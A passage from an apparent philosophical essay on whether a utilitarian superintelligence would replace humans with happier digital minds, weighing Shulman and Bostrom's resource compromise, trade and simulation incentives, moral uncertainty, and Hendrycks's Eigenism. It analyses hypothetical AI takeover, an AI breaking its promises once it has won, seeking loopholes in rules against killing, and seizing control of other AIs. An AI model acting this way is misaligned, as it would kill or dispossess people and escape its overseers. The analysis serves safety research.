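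The AI in the replacement argument is also more consistent than the minds Christiano describes. If it reflected thoroughly, it has no special concern for humans left, but if it reflected only about as thoroughly as people usually do, it may still have some. A committed utilitarian who gives away most of her salary may still buy her mother a birthday present. A superintelligence that was similarly inconsistent with a billionth of its resources could leave eight billion people alive.

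### The 0.01 per cent compromise

An AI with no special concern for humans could still spare them in exchange for something. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide the world's resources: everything for humans, everything for super-beneficiaries, or 99.99 per cent for super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent for humans. A total utilitarian would consider the third 99.99 per cent as good as the second. Ordinary humans might consider it more than 90 per cent as good as having everything, because the total is so large. Even if the only resource were the Sun, 0.01 per cent of its output would give each of eight billion people almost five trillion watts, or two billion times as much as the average person uses now.

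If the humans and the utilitarian AI each have an even chance of taking everything, each can expect about half of what it wants, and both would do much better by agreeing to share. The humans should accept the compromise unless they are more than 90 per cent sure of winning, and the AI should accept unless it is more than 99.99 per cent sure.

An AI that is certain it has already won can gain another 0.01 per cent by breaking its agreement to leave humans that share. Humans could also lose their share even if everyone behaved fairly by present standards, which Shulman and Bostrom regard as the harder problem. Digital minds could soon form an enormous majority, and if they had equal votes they would control taxes and property law. If everyone received the same basic income, each new batch of digital minds would lower it, until it could support a digital mind but not a human.

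They suggest limits on digital reproduction, arguing that we would surely restrict a machine that let people produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste. They also suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to keep the agreement and will design their successors to want the same. They point out that societies already protect minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, the white rhino and the British Royal Family. They worry, though, that it may be wrong to design minds to consent. A more important point for the replacement argument is that this plan needs minds that care about keeping the agreement as well as about welfare, so it works by making premise 6 false.

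### Shulman and Knutsson on binding oneself

Shulman made a broader case for sharing in 2019, in a forum thread titled *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?* Ngo had started the thread to ask about Knutsson's case of killing and replacing everyone on Earth. Shulman said he was not a utilitarian, though he was more sympathetic to consequentialism than most people. He rejected the killing mainly because it breaks the kind of agreement that people with different values could all accept. He also thought a willingness to kill would be bad for utilitarians themselves, because people who know that utilitarians would kill them for a slightly better world will try to stop utilitarians from gaining power. He concluded that utilitarians should commit in advance not to do it, and enjoy the benefits of cooperation.

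He added that the gain from killing would be absurdly small. Citing a passage in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he said it would be "ludicrously monomaniacal and overconfident" not to leave existing beings one galaxy out of billions, let alone one solar system. He thought even someone completely convinced of consequentialism would have wanted to promise this beforehand.

Knutsson replied by imagining a totalitarian leader so powerful that everyone else's wishes make no practical difference. Such a leader has nothing to gain from cooperating and may never have promised anything. It is also unclear whether people can bind themselves with such a promise, and Shulman's answer works only if everyone who might ever be in the leader's position does so.

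Shulman thought even this leader would have practical reasons to hold back. The leader might be living in a computer simulation run to see how he behaves, or might one day meet aliens. His choice might also be evidence about what dictators with other ideologies are doing on other planets. Knutsson answered that these possibilities might be too unlikely to matter, or that new discoveries might rule them out. Shulman accepted that the leader would commit the atrocity in a hypothetical case without any of these possibilities. He took this as a reason for everyone else to keep such people out of power while they still can.

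Shulman and Knutsson disagree less than they seem to, because they are considering different stages. Shulman is persuasive about a utilitarian who still needs other people, as an AI in development does. Its developers would be more willing to release it if they knew that it would leave people a share, so it has a strong reason to promise one. Knutsson is asking what happens afterwards. The promise then protects people only if the AI has really changed what it wants or has given up the power to break its word. If it promised only because promising was useful, it will reconsider whether to keep the promise.

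Another participant, Wei Dai, imagined that nearly all humans had become utilitarians and colonized the universe before anyone invented more efficient minds. Utilitarianism would then require them all to accept being replaced. Hardly anyone would be left to bargain for a human share, which trade can protect only while somebody wants to keep it. Michael St. Jules found this kind of replacement much less repugnant, because the people would be acting on their own beliefs and not necessarily harming anyone else.

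### What humans could offer

Yudkowsky's essay replies to people who think that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Earth receives the same fraction of the Sun's output as $77 is of the $170 billion fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77, but whether he does depends on whether he wants to.

Commenters objected that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, roughly 0.1 per cent of his wealth, and would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species. One of them added that humans are asking to keep something they already have, which seems a smaller request than asking for a gift. Another imagined a distant future model, GPT-100, explaining that if it gave humans an Earth, the 99 earlier versions would all want one too. A hundred Earths would still take only 4.5 parts in 100 million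 of the sunlight.

Arnault's gifts are good evidence that the rich often spare a little, but the AI in the replacement argument is more like an Arnault who has decided that every dollar must go wherever it does the most good. He would refuse you the $77 because he cares about other people, whom it could help more.

Some people hope that humans could earn their sunlight by working. They appeal to the law of comparative advantage, which shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania, but trade still cuts the work Freedonia needs from 26 hours to 25 and Sylvania's from 50 to 45. The law compares trading only with not trading, so it doesn't show that Freedonia would gain more by trading than by taking Sylvania's land. Horses still had a comparative advantage in something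 after the car arrived, but their owners sent many of them to slaughter because their work was no longer worth the hay. In the energy example, a person's work would have to be worth more than that of 120 digital minds to justify the power the person uses.

One commenter thought Yudkowsky had left out the drawbacks of taking resources from humans. People fight back, laws and customs protect them, and other AIs may fear an AI that preys on the weak. Since raw materials are plentiful elsewhere, even small drawbacks could outweigh what an AI would gain from human bodies. Others replied that a sufficiently advanced AI could kill everyone before anybody noticed. The two sides disagreed about whether one AI would suddenly become far more capable than all the others, and neither had much evidence.

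Humans might also be able to influence an AI that takes over by offering resources they would have only if they had kept control. Christiano suggested that if humans do keep control of the universe, they could run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and give resources to those that treat their humans kindly. An AI that seems to have won could not be sure that it wasn't in one of these simulations. This could work even on an AI with no special concern for humans, since it could use the reward to create happy minds. Suppose humans had a one in ten chance of keeping control and would give a billionth of the universe. On average, the AI would gain a tenth of a billionth of the universe by being kind, about twelve times what it would lose from a month's delay. If the humans' chance were only one in a thousand, the same offer would be too small to outweigh the delay.

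Habryka found trade a stronger reason for hope than kindness, but he said the argument is partly circular because people have nothing to bargain with unless they have some chance of ending up in control. He is right, since the value of their offer falls in proportion to that chance.

An AI might instead spare humans to look reliable to other AIs. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that an AI that killed its makers would look like an unreliable partner to any alien superintelligence it met later, and that it could avoid this by keeping humans, using few resources. Someone else answered that a superintelligence would see humans as a kind of rock, and that nobody distrusts a trading partner for having broken rocks. The first commenter's best reply was that the AI can't know in advance what aliens will think of humans.

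### When moral uncertainty helps

An AI might also leave humans a share because it suspects that total utilitarianism is wrong. How much this helps humans depends on how the AI handles that doubt.

Suppose the AI is 99 per cent sure that only people who already exist matter, and 1 per cent sure of total utilitarianism, on which total welfare matters. It could multiply the number of lives at stake on each theory by that theory's probability. Sparing people saves eight billion lives on the first theory. The second also counts the digital lives that could replace them. Earth's sunlight could support about nine quadrillion of these, and 1 per cent of that is 90 trillion. The AI would therefore replace everyone, even though it thinks total utilitarianism is almost certainly false. This method would protect people only if the AI put the probability of total utilitarianism below about one in a million.

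The result is very different if the AI doesn't give a theory more weight because more is at stake under it. It could score outcomes under each theory on the same scale, from 0 for the worst available outcome to 1 for the best. The probability of the theory that protects people then plays the same role as *w* in the threshold calculation. A one-in-a-billion probability for the theory that protects people would be enough to justify a ten-year delay, even if the AI were almost certain of total utilitarianism.

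Shulman and Bostrom mention both possibilities, but think it more plausible that an uncertain agent should set aside at least some resources for existing humans, even if it believes that super-beneficiaries would probably make better use of them. Their judgement seems reasonable, but it is hard to prove because philosophers have no agreed way to compare the stakes of one moral theory with those of another. Large stakes can also work in people's favour. If the AI gives any probability to a theory on which killing is infinitely bad, and multiplies stakes by probabilities, it will never kill anyone, whatever the benefit.

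Moral uncertainty has no effect on an AI that isn't trying to find out what is right. An AI might want as much welfare as possible without basing that desire on a moral theory that could turn out to be false. In the same way, someone who loves chess doesn't play less of it in case draughts is objectively the better game. Developers who hope to rely on moral doubt would need to build an AI that wants to act rightly and thinks it might be mistaken about how.

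### Survival, comfort or control

An AI with only a faint wish for humanity to survive would satisfy it with as few resources as it could. A thousand people in a reserve would keep the species going on 100 kilowatts of food energy. The AI could also let everyone alive today live out a normal life but allow no more births. In the discussion beneath *But why would the AI kill us?*, one commenter gave perhaps a 20 per cent chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99 per cent of people after taking over, but did not count ending humanity by preventing births as killing. Humanity could therefore end even if low estimates of the death toll are correct.

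A share like the one Shulman and Bostrom describe would give people every comfort if they could keep it. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay doubted they could, and compared humans to dogs that own property. A dog can't check whether a contract is fair, so it would soon lose everything to anyone clever enough to write one. The commenter proposed a basic income so that no loss would be permanent. Someone else thought humans would still be pets at best, perhaps with great personal freedom but no influence on the course of civilization. A third person replied that being a happy pet is better than being dead.

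Shulman thinks most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls the distant galaxies. Soares suspects that many of them would change their minds if they thought about it longer. He cares most about what happens to the rest of the universe, so whether humans keep a reserve or go extinct matters less to him.

Real control would include the freedom to have children and settle new places, which is hard to fit into a fixed share. If human energy use grew by 1 per cent a year from today's level, it would reach the Sun's entire output in about 3,000 years. An AI that wanted to keep the human share small would have to stop this growth at some point, whether or not humans agreed.

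## The dispute over giving AIs impartial concern

Developers can't choose how efficient digital minds will be, but they have some influence over what an AI cares about. If impartial concern for welfare is dangerous, they could try to build AIs that put people first and give second place to animals and any digital minds that can suffer.

*Suicidal Compassion*, which AI Frontiers published in September 2026, argues forcefully against impartial AIs. *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a forum post that recommends the essay, attributes it to Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and co-authored *Utility Engineering*.

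### A vote to keep humans in charge

Hendrycks accepts that many utilitarians would rather share the future than see humanity end. But he argues in the AI Frontiers essay that nobody controls AI well enough to guarantee a division like Shulman and Bostrom's, which would leave 0.01 per cent for humans. Developers may instead have to choose between securing human survival and preserving the chance of a far happier universe. Someone who decides by expected welfare will accept a risk of extinction if the possible gain is large enough.

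Hendrycks gives the example of a democratic vote to limit the power of AIs and keep humans in control of society. A utilitarian might think this locks in a much worse future and be tempted to release a utilitarian AI that could take over. Hendrycks also notes that researchers at Bostrom's now-closed Future of Humanity Institute sometimes distinguished "x-risk", meaning threats to all intelligent life that originates on Earth, including AIs, from "hx-risk", meaning threats to humans. If humans died out and happy AIs inherited the universe, that would be a catastrophe for humans but hardly one for Earth-originating intelligent life as a whole.

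In the voting example, the AI has utilitarian values, but a person decides to release it. If developers trained every AI to put humans first, that person would have no utilitarian AI to release but could still try to train one. The essay therefore describes two dangers, impartial AIs and impartial people with access to powerful AIs, which need different remedies.

There is little evidence about the views of the people who shape AI values. The AI Frontiers essay claims that many of these engineers and philosophers have roots in effective altruism, that Anthropic has the strongest concentration of utilitarians, and that people from the movement hold leading alignment positions at OpenAI and DeepMind. It names a few individuals but cites no survey, and it concedes that perhaps none of them would endorse human extinction. People with roots in effective altruism also do not necessarily accept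 total utilitarianism.

The essay's only figures for how common such views are are two informal estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley. He guesses that about 5 per cent of AI professionals would accept human extinction because they think AI will be fitter to survive, and that about 10 per cent are comfortable with it because they think AI will be morally superior. Hendrycks treats the second group as utilitarians. But someone could expect AIs to be morally superior without adding up anyone's welfare. Dietrich's reason was that they would be less cruel than we are.

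Even a company full of utilitarians might not produce a utilitarian AI. Mazeika and colleagues tested models including some from OpenAI and Anthropic, and GPT-4o's answers, taken at face value, showed favouritism.

### Replies to the essay

A commenter on *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* objected that effective altruists worry about human extinction almost obsessively. The commenter added that a utilitarian can want humans to stay in control because AIs might have no welfare, have bad lives or fail to create a flourishing future. These doubts about premise 3 are good reasons for caution now, but they would weaken if researchers found strong evidence that digital minds were happy.

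The same commenter complained that Hendrycks assumes impartiality must be wrong because he dislikes its conclusions, which slave owners would have disliked too. The comparison shows that an unwelcome conclusion doesn't refute a principle, but it supports only the milder form of impartiality, which gives equal weight to existing people. That was reason enough to free enslaved people, who existed and wanted to be free. The case for replacing humans requires giving the same weight to beings that have not been created.

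Another participant argued that people who want a flourishing AI successor still have to solve the alignment problem, since a misaligned AI would pursue some arbitrary goal instead of welfare. Someone replied that an AI told to maximize its own wellbeing might do so very well and wipe out humans along the way. Both claims could be true. The first gives a utilitarian a reason not to release just any powerful AI, but it wouldn't deter one who believes that a particular AI already has the right values.

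### What an AI that put humans first might neglect

Yudkowsky once proposed that a superintelligence should follow humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The standard version is based only on what humans would want, so animals and digital minds would get whatever protection humans would, on reflection, want for them.

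Some philosophers think an AI should take the interests of all sentient beings into account directly. They imagine an AI that consulted only men, or only the chief executive of the company that built it. Everyone else might do well if those consulted proved generous after enough thought, but few people would want to depend on that. Animals have more reason to worry about an AI that consults only humans, given how humans treat them on factory farms.

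The harm could be enormous. People who loved nature might ask an AI to spread wild animals to other planets, where most of them could live short and painful lives. An AI might run detailed simulations of human history, including the wars and famines, in which the simulated minds really suffered. It might even control its subprograms with something like the pain that evolved in animals to control their behavior.

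An AI can avoid all this without wanting to replace anyone. Concern for existing beings is enough to protect a hen already in a cage, but not to prevent a simulation full of misery, because its inhabitants don't exist until it starts. To rule that out, the AI has to give some weight to possible beings, but it could count their suffering as a reason not to create them without counting their happiness as a reason to create them. On the island with ten people and one power station, this AI would refuse to build a thousand suffering minds and would see no need to build a thousand happy ones.

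This asymmetry is hard to justify, since it is strange for future misery to matter so much and future happiness not at all. Any child might turn out to be miserable, so an AI that took this risk too seriously would discourage people from having children. Still, the asymmetry shows that protecting animals and digital minds from suffering doesn't require the version of premise 2 that threatens humans.

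### Should a utilitarian want to delay AI?

Some people in effective altruism think that impartial concern undermines the usual argument for slowing AI down. That argument is that extinction would prevent so many future lives that even a small reduction in its probability is worth a long delay. This makes sense for an asteroid, which would leave no civilization behind. But if AIs killed everyone, they might build their own civilization. A utilitarian who wants to prevent this needs a reason to think the AIs' civilization would contain less value than ours.

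Those who press this argument accept that any of three possibilities could support a utilitarian case for delay: the AIs might not be conscious, they might create a great deal of suffering, or humans might be more likely to spread happiness. But they complain that people seldom argue for these possibilities, and they suspect that many who talk about future welfare actually want the human species to survive for its own sake.

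Concern for people alive today doesn't automatically favour delay either. Suppose 68 million people die each year and advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths from its first day, which is very optimistic. A ten-year delay would then let 680 million people die, about 8.3 per cent of the world's population. To save more people now alive than it lets die, the delay has to lower the probability that AI kills everyone by more than 8.3 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of those deaths, the threshold is about 0.8 points.

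One reply is that our descendants will share much of our culture and biology, and so will probably care about much of what we care about, whereas an AI civilization may not. The other side answers that AIs won't have random values, since people will train them on human data. However, an AI might learn the word "welfare" from us but come to mean by it intense pleasure that nobody in particular enjoys. It could then weigh everyone's welfare impartially and still produce a universe of hedonium that humans would reject however long they thought about it. Habryka had this kind of possibility in mind when he expected to be horrified by the results of an AI's reflection.

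If there are moral truths that any careful thinker could discover, the AI might be right to replace us, and our horror at the idea might be a mistake. Developers don't know whether such truths exist, let alone whether their AI would find them. But people who postponed creating a happy digital population could still create it later, while an AI that had killed everyone could not bring them back if it changed its mind. Keeping the choice open seems worth some loss from waiting.

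### Successors who don't need to be happy

Some people would accept replacement for reasons other than welfare. The AI Frontiers essay calls the belief that AIs should replace humans "successionism", and distinguishes utilitarians from accelerationists, who want more intelligence, complexity and energy use. It quotes Richard Sutton, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, saying that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that we should not resist it. Guillaume Verdon, a prominent accelerationist, speaks of following the "will of the universe". Larry Page, a former chief executive of Google, reportedly called digital life the natural and desirable next step.

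If highly intelligent machines filled the galaxy but felt nothing, someone who valued intelligence for its own sake could still call this a great success. A welfarist who thinks welfare requires sentience would consider the galaxy as worthless as an empty one. Evidence that digital minds felt nothing would therefore defeat the welfare argument for replacing humans, but not the accelerationist argument.

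The appeal to inevitability is weak on its own, because people still go to the doctor even though everyone's death is inevitable. Sutton also said he thought human extinction would be OK if we were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be. Whether a utilitarian could agree depends on what makes a universe good.

### Care weighted by connection

Hendrycks's alternative to impartiality is a theory on which we should care more about those who are more closely connected to us. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, writes it as

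*S* = Σ *c*(*i*) × *w*(*i*),

where *w*(*i*) is the welfare of being *i* and *c*(*i*) measures how much of the agent's identity that being carries. If *c* is 1 for the agent and 0 for everyone else, the formula describes an egoist. If it is the same for everyone, the formula describes a utilitarian.

Identity here means a pattern of information, such as memories, relationships and values. Hendrycks's simplified measure of connectedness treats the pattern as independent pieces and divides the credit for each piece equally among everyone who carries it. Suppose an AI's pattern has 100 equal pieces, and it shares ten of them with Maria and nobody else. Maria gets half the credit for those ten, so her connectedness is 0.05. A piece shared by a billion people adds almost nothing to any one person's connectedness.

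This division of credit stops a population from scoring higher through numbers alone. In a community of the ten islanders, each has 10 units of welfare. If 90 per cent of the community's pattern is private history, split evenly among them, and the other 10 per cent is general knowledge, their connectedness adds up to 1 and *S* is 10. If a thousand digital minds, also with 10 units of welfare each, replace them and share only the general knowledge, the minds' connectedness adds up to 0.1 and *S* falls to 1. *S* would also be 1 with a billion such minds.

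If the newcomers are happier, with 200 units of welfare each, *S* is 0.1 × 200 = 20, and the theory favors replacement. Hendrycks proves that adding a vast population lowers the community's score when the newcomers are barely happy, but adding one raises the score when they are happier than the people already there. His theory is therefore a more secure defense against Parfit's population Z than against Nozick's utility monster. He describes the monster as having no connection to the community, which would reduce its weight to zero. But minds trained on human writing would share much of our general knowledge, so they would have some connection to the community.

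The AI would also have reason to convert people into digital minds. Suppose it copies a person's whole pattern into a digital mind that is twice as happy. The two share the credit, so the score for each unit of connectedness rises from 10 to 15. Deleting the original raises it to 20. Hendrycks says he is not proposing to replace embodied people with simulations, because a living person is the densest carrier of their own pattern. But a perfect copy would carry that pattern just as densely, and the theory holds that hardware doesn't determine identity.

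### What a loyal AI owes a stranger

Hendrycks hopes that an AI that has shared years of private history with someone will protect that person as part of itself, but it is less clear what the AI would do for everyone else.

To illustrate the theory, Hendrycks estimates how connected a typical person is to others. A spouse scores 0.093 and a close AI companion 0.070, assuming the AI is sentient. A stranger in a foreign country scores about 6 × 10⁻¹³. All 8.1 billion strangers, at home and abroad, add up to about 0.007.

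He gives no such figures for an AI, but suppose one cared about its human companion at 0.070 and about strangers as a typical person does. If every stranger has 40 good years left, at one unit a year, their deaths would cost

40 × 0.007 = 0.28.

Five extra years for the companion would be worth

5 × 0.070 = 0.35.

By itself, the formula implies that the AI should let 8.1 billion people die so that one person can live five years longer. The true loss might be even smaller, because the strangers' share of any common knowledge would pass to the survivors.

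Hendrycks thinks agents have strong reasons to uphold norms against harming people, and that an AI which discarded weaker partners would lose the trust of other AIs. His main argument is that different AIs would have bonds with different people, so an attack on humanity would threaten many AIs at once and they would join forces against it. Distant humans would then depend mostly on other people's AIs for their safety. That could work if power were spread evenly, but not if one AI became much stronger than the rest. People too poor to have an AI companion would also have to rely on the loyalty of AIs that barely knew of them.

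He also concedes that a single model serving hundreds of millions of people in the same way is connected to none of them, so it would lose nothing of itself by destroying any one of them. He therefore regards personalization and privacy as safety features, because a shared history is valuable to the AI only while it remains private. A developer could not get the protection he describes just by training a general-purpose model to believe in Eigenism.

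The blog post *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* raises two other objections to the theory. The first is that you should help your wife for her own sake, not because she is partly you. The second is that a million tortured copies of Bob would split the concern that one Bob would have received, so making the copies hardly matters. That is a serious defect in a theory meant for digital minds, which are easy to copy. A commenter on the forum post noticed that in the estimates a family dog counts for about three-quarters as much as all foreign strangers combined. Hendrycks calls the figures illustrative, but small corrections would not fix a discrepancy that large.

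### Other ways to design the AI

Developers have options besides total utilitarianism and Eigenism. The table shows which of the six premises each design removes and how people might still be displaced under it.

| Design | Premise it removes | How replacement might still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial care with firm limits on killing and coercion | 5 | The AI persuades people to have no children |
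| Care for existing beings and their wishes | 2 | The AI lets humanity die out after everyone alive has had a full life |
| Care weighted by connection | 2 | The AI converts people into happier copies |
| Deference to human decisions | None, but the AI doesn't act on its conclusion | The people in charge choose replacement |
| Several values at once | 6 | The AI keeps a token population |

Firm limits are the easiest of these to write down. Hendrycks doubts they would last, because a mind that is merely constrained has no deep reason to stay loyal once the constraint weakens. This is a good objection to limits imposed from outside, but it is weaker against an AI that sincerely believes killing is wrong, since such an AI isn't looking for a chance to break the limit.

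But an AI that still wanted to use people's resources for happier minds would have a motive to look for loopholes in the rule. It might build a successor without the rule, or let another AI do the killing. Developers could close these loopholes by telling it to prevent such killings, not just avoid committing them. But then it would have a reason to take control of every other AI, and perhaps of every laboratory that might build one.

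An AI that cares about existing beings would have neither permission nor desire to replace the islanders, so it would have no reason to search for loopholes. But if someone else created a billion digital minds, the AI would have to find energy for them too, and people could lose most of what they have. To prevent this, the AI would have to help limit the creation of new minds.

A deferential AI could accept all six premises and still do as people decided, which would give humans time to find mistakes in its values. Developers would have to specify whom it defers to. In Hendrycks's voting example, an AI that deferred to the public would accept the limits on its power, while one that deferred to the employee who released it might help to overturn them. Deference would also do little to protect animals, since an AI that always obeyed would run a factory farm if its owners asked.

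The AI Frontiers essay proposes that the US government block the influence of utilitarians inside AI companies, whom it calls an insider threat. It predicts that this will become easier as AIs do more of the AI research and companies depend less on individual employees. The public would have more say if the government represented it well. But a government that could remove one moral view from AI development could remove others, and fewer employees would be in a position to object.

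An AI with several values might care about total welfare, keep its promises, respect people's wishes and want humanity to continue. It would favour killing everyone only if it gave welfare enough weight to override all the others. This gives some protection against errors in training, though one bad training method could distort several values at once. The main drawback is that developers can't easily predict how the AI will settle a new conflict between its values. It might respect the vote to limit AIs, for example, or decide that the welfare at stake justified an exception.

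Developers could combine these designs. An AI might care about what existing people and animals want, refuse to create miserable minds, and let people decide whether to create happy ones. It could also have a firm rule against killing, which would matter only if its care for people were weaker than its developers believed.
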